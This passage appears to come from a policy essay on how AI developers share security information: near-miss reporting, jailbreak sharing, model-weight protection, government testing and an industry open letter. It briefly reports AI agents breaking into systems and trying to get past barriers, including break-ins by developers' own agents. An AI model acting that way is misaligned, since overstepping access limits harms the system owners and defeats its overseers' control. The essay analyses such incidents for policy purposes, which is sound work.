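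SAFE would also collect near misses. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted by Muncaster, thinks these would be the most valuable reports. A break-in is reported in the news, but when an agent tries and fails to get past a barrier, other companies running similar agents never hear about it.

Silence about stolen weights tells outsiders even less, since California's law rarely requires a developer to report such a theft.

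### How well do the predictions hold up?

Much of this record is what one would expect from the older industries. The Forum, with only a few members, reached an agreement before any disaster forced it to. Its members report sharing jailbreaks, which reveal little about their business plans, and have published much less about how they protect their weights. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, signed an open letter urging collective action and more sharing of threat information. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that they made no specific commitments and set no deadlines. Public gestures like this take little effort, and an industry that expects regulation has a reason to make them.

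The match is less impressive than it looks, though, because anyone who makes these predictions in late 2026 already knows most of what happened. The predictions would deserve more credit if someone had written them down in July 2023.

Developers have also been more open than the predictions suggest in two ways. They gave government testers unreleased models, even though fear of officials might have deterred them. They may have wanted free expert testing, or hoped that cooperating would make mandatory tests less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of break-ins by their own agents, even though rivals could use these accounts to win customers. The victims could have gone public anyway, so keeping quiet might have hurt the companies more. Outsiders can't know how many incidents the companies did not disclose.

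It is too early to expect much evidence of reduced harm. The Forum's sharing agreement is 21 months old, the expanded testing agreements are seven months old, and Gold Eagle is less than five months old. Even early growth would not reliably predict what happens later, since the government's free sharing service grew for about four years and then lost most of its members.

Seven companies promised more than three years ago to secure their model weights, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for how little the public knows about that security. California has since required large developers to publish how they protect their unreleased weights, a disclosure the voluntary commitments did not include.
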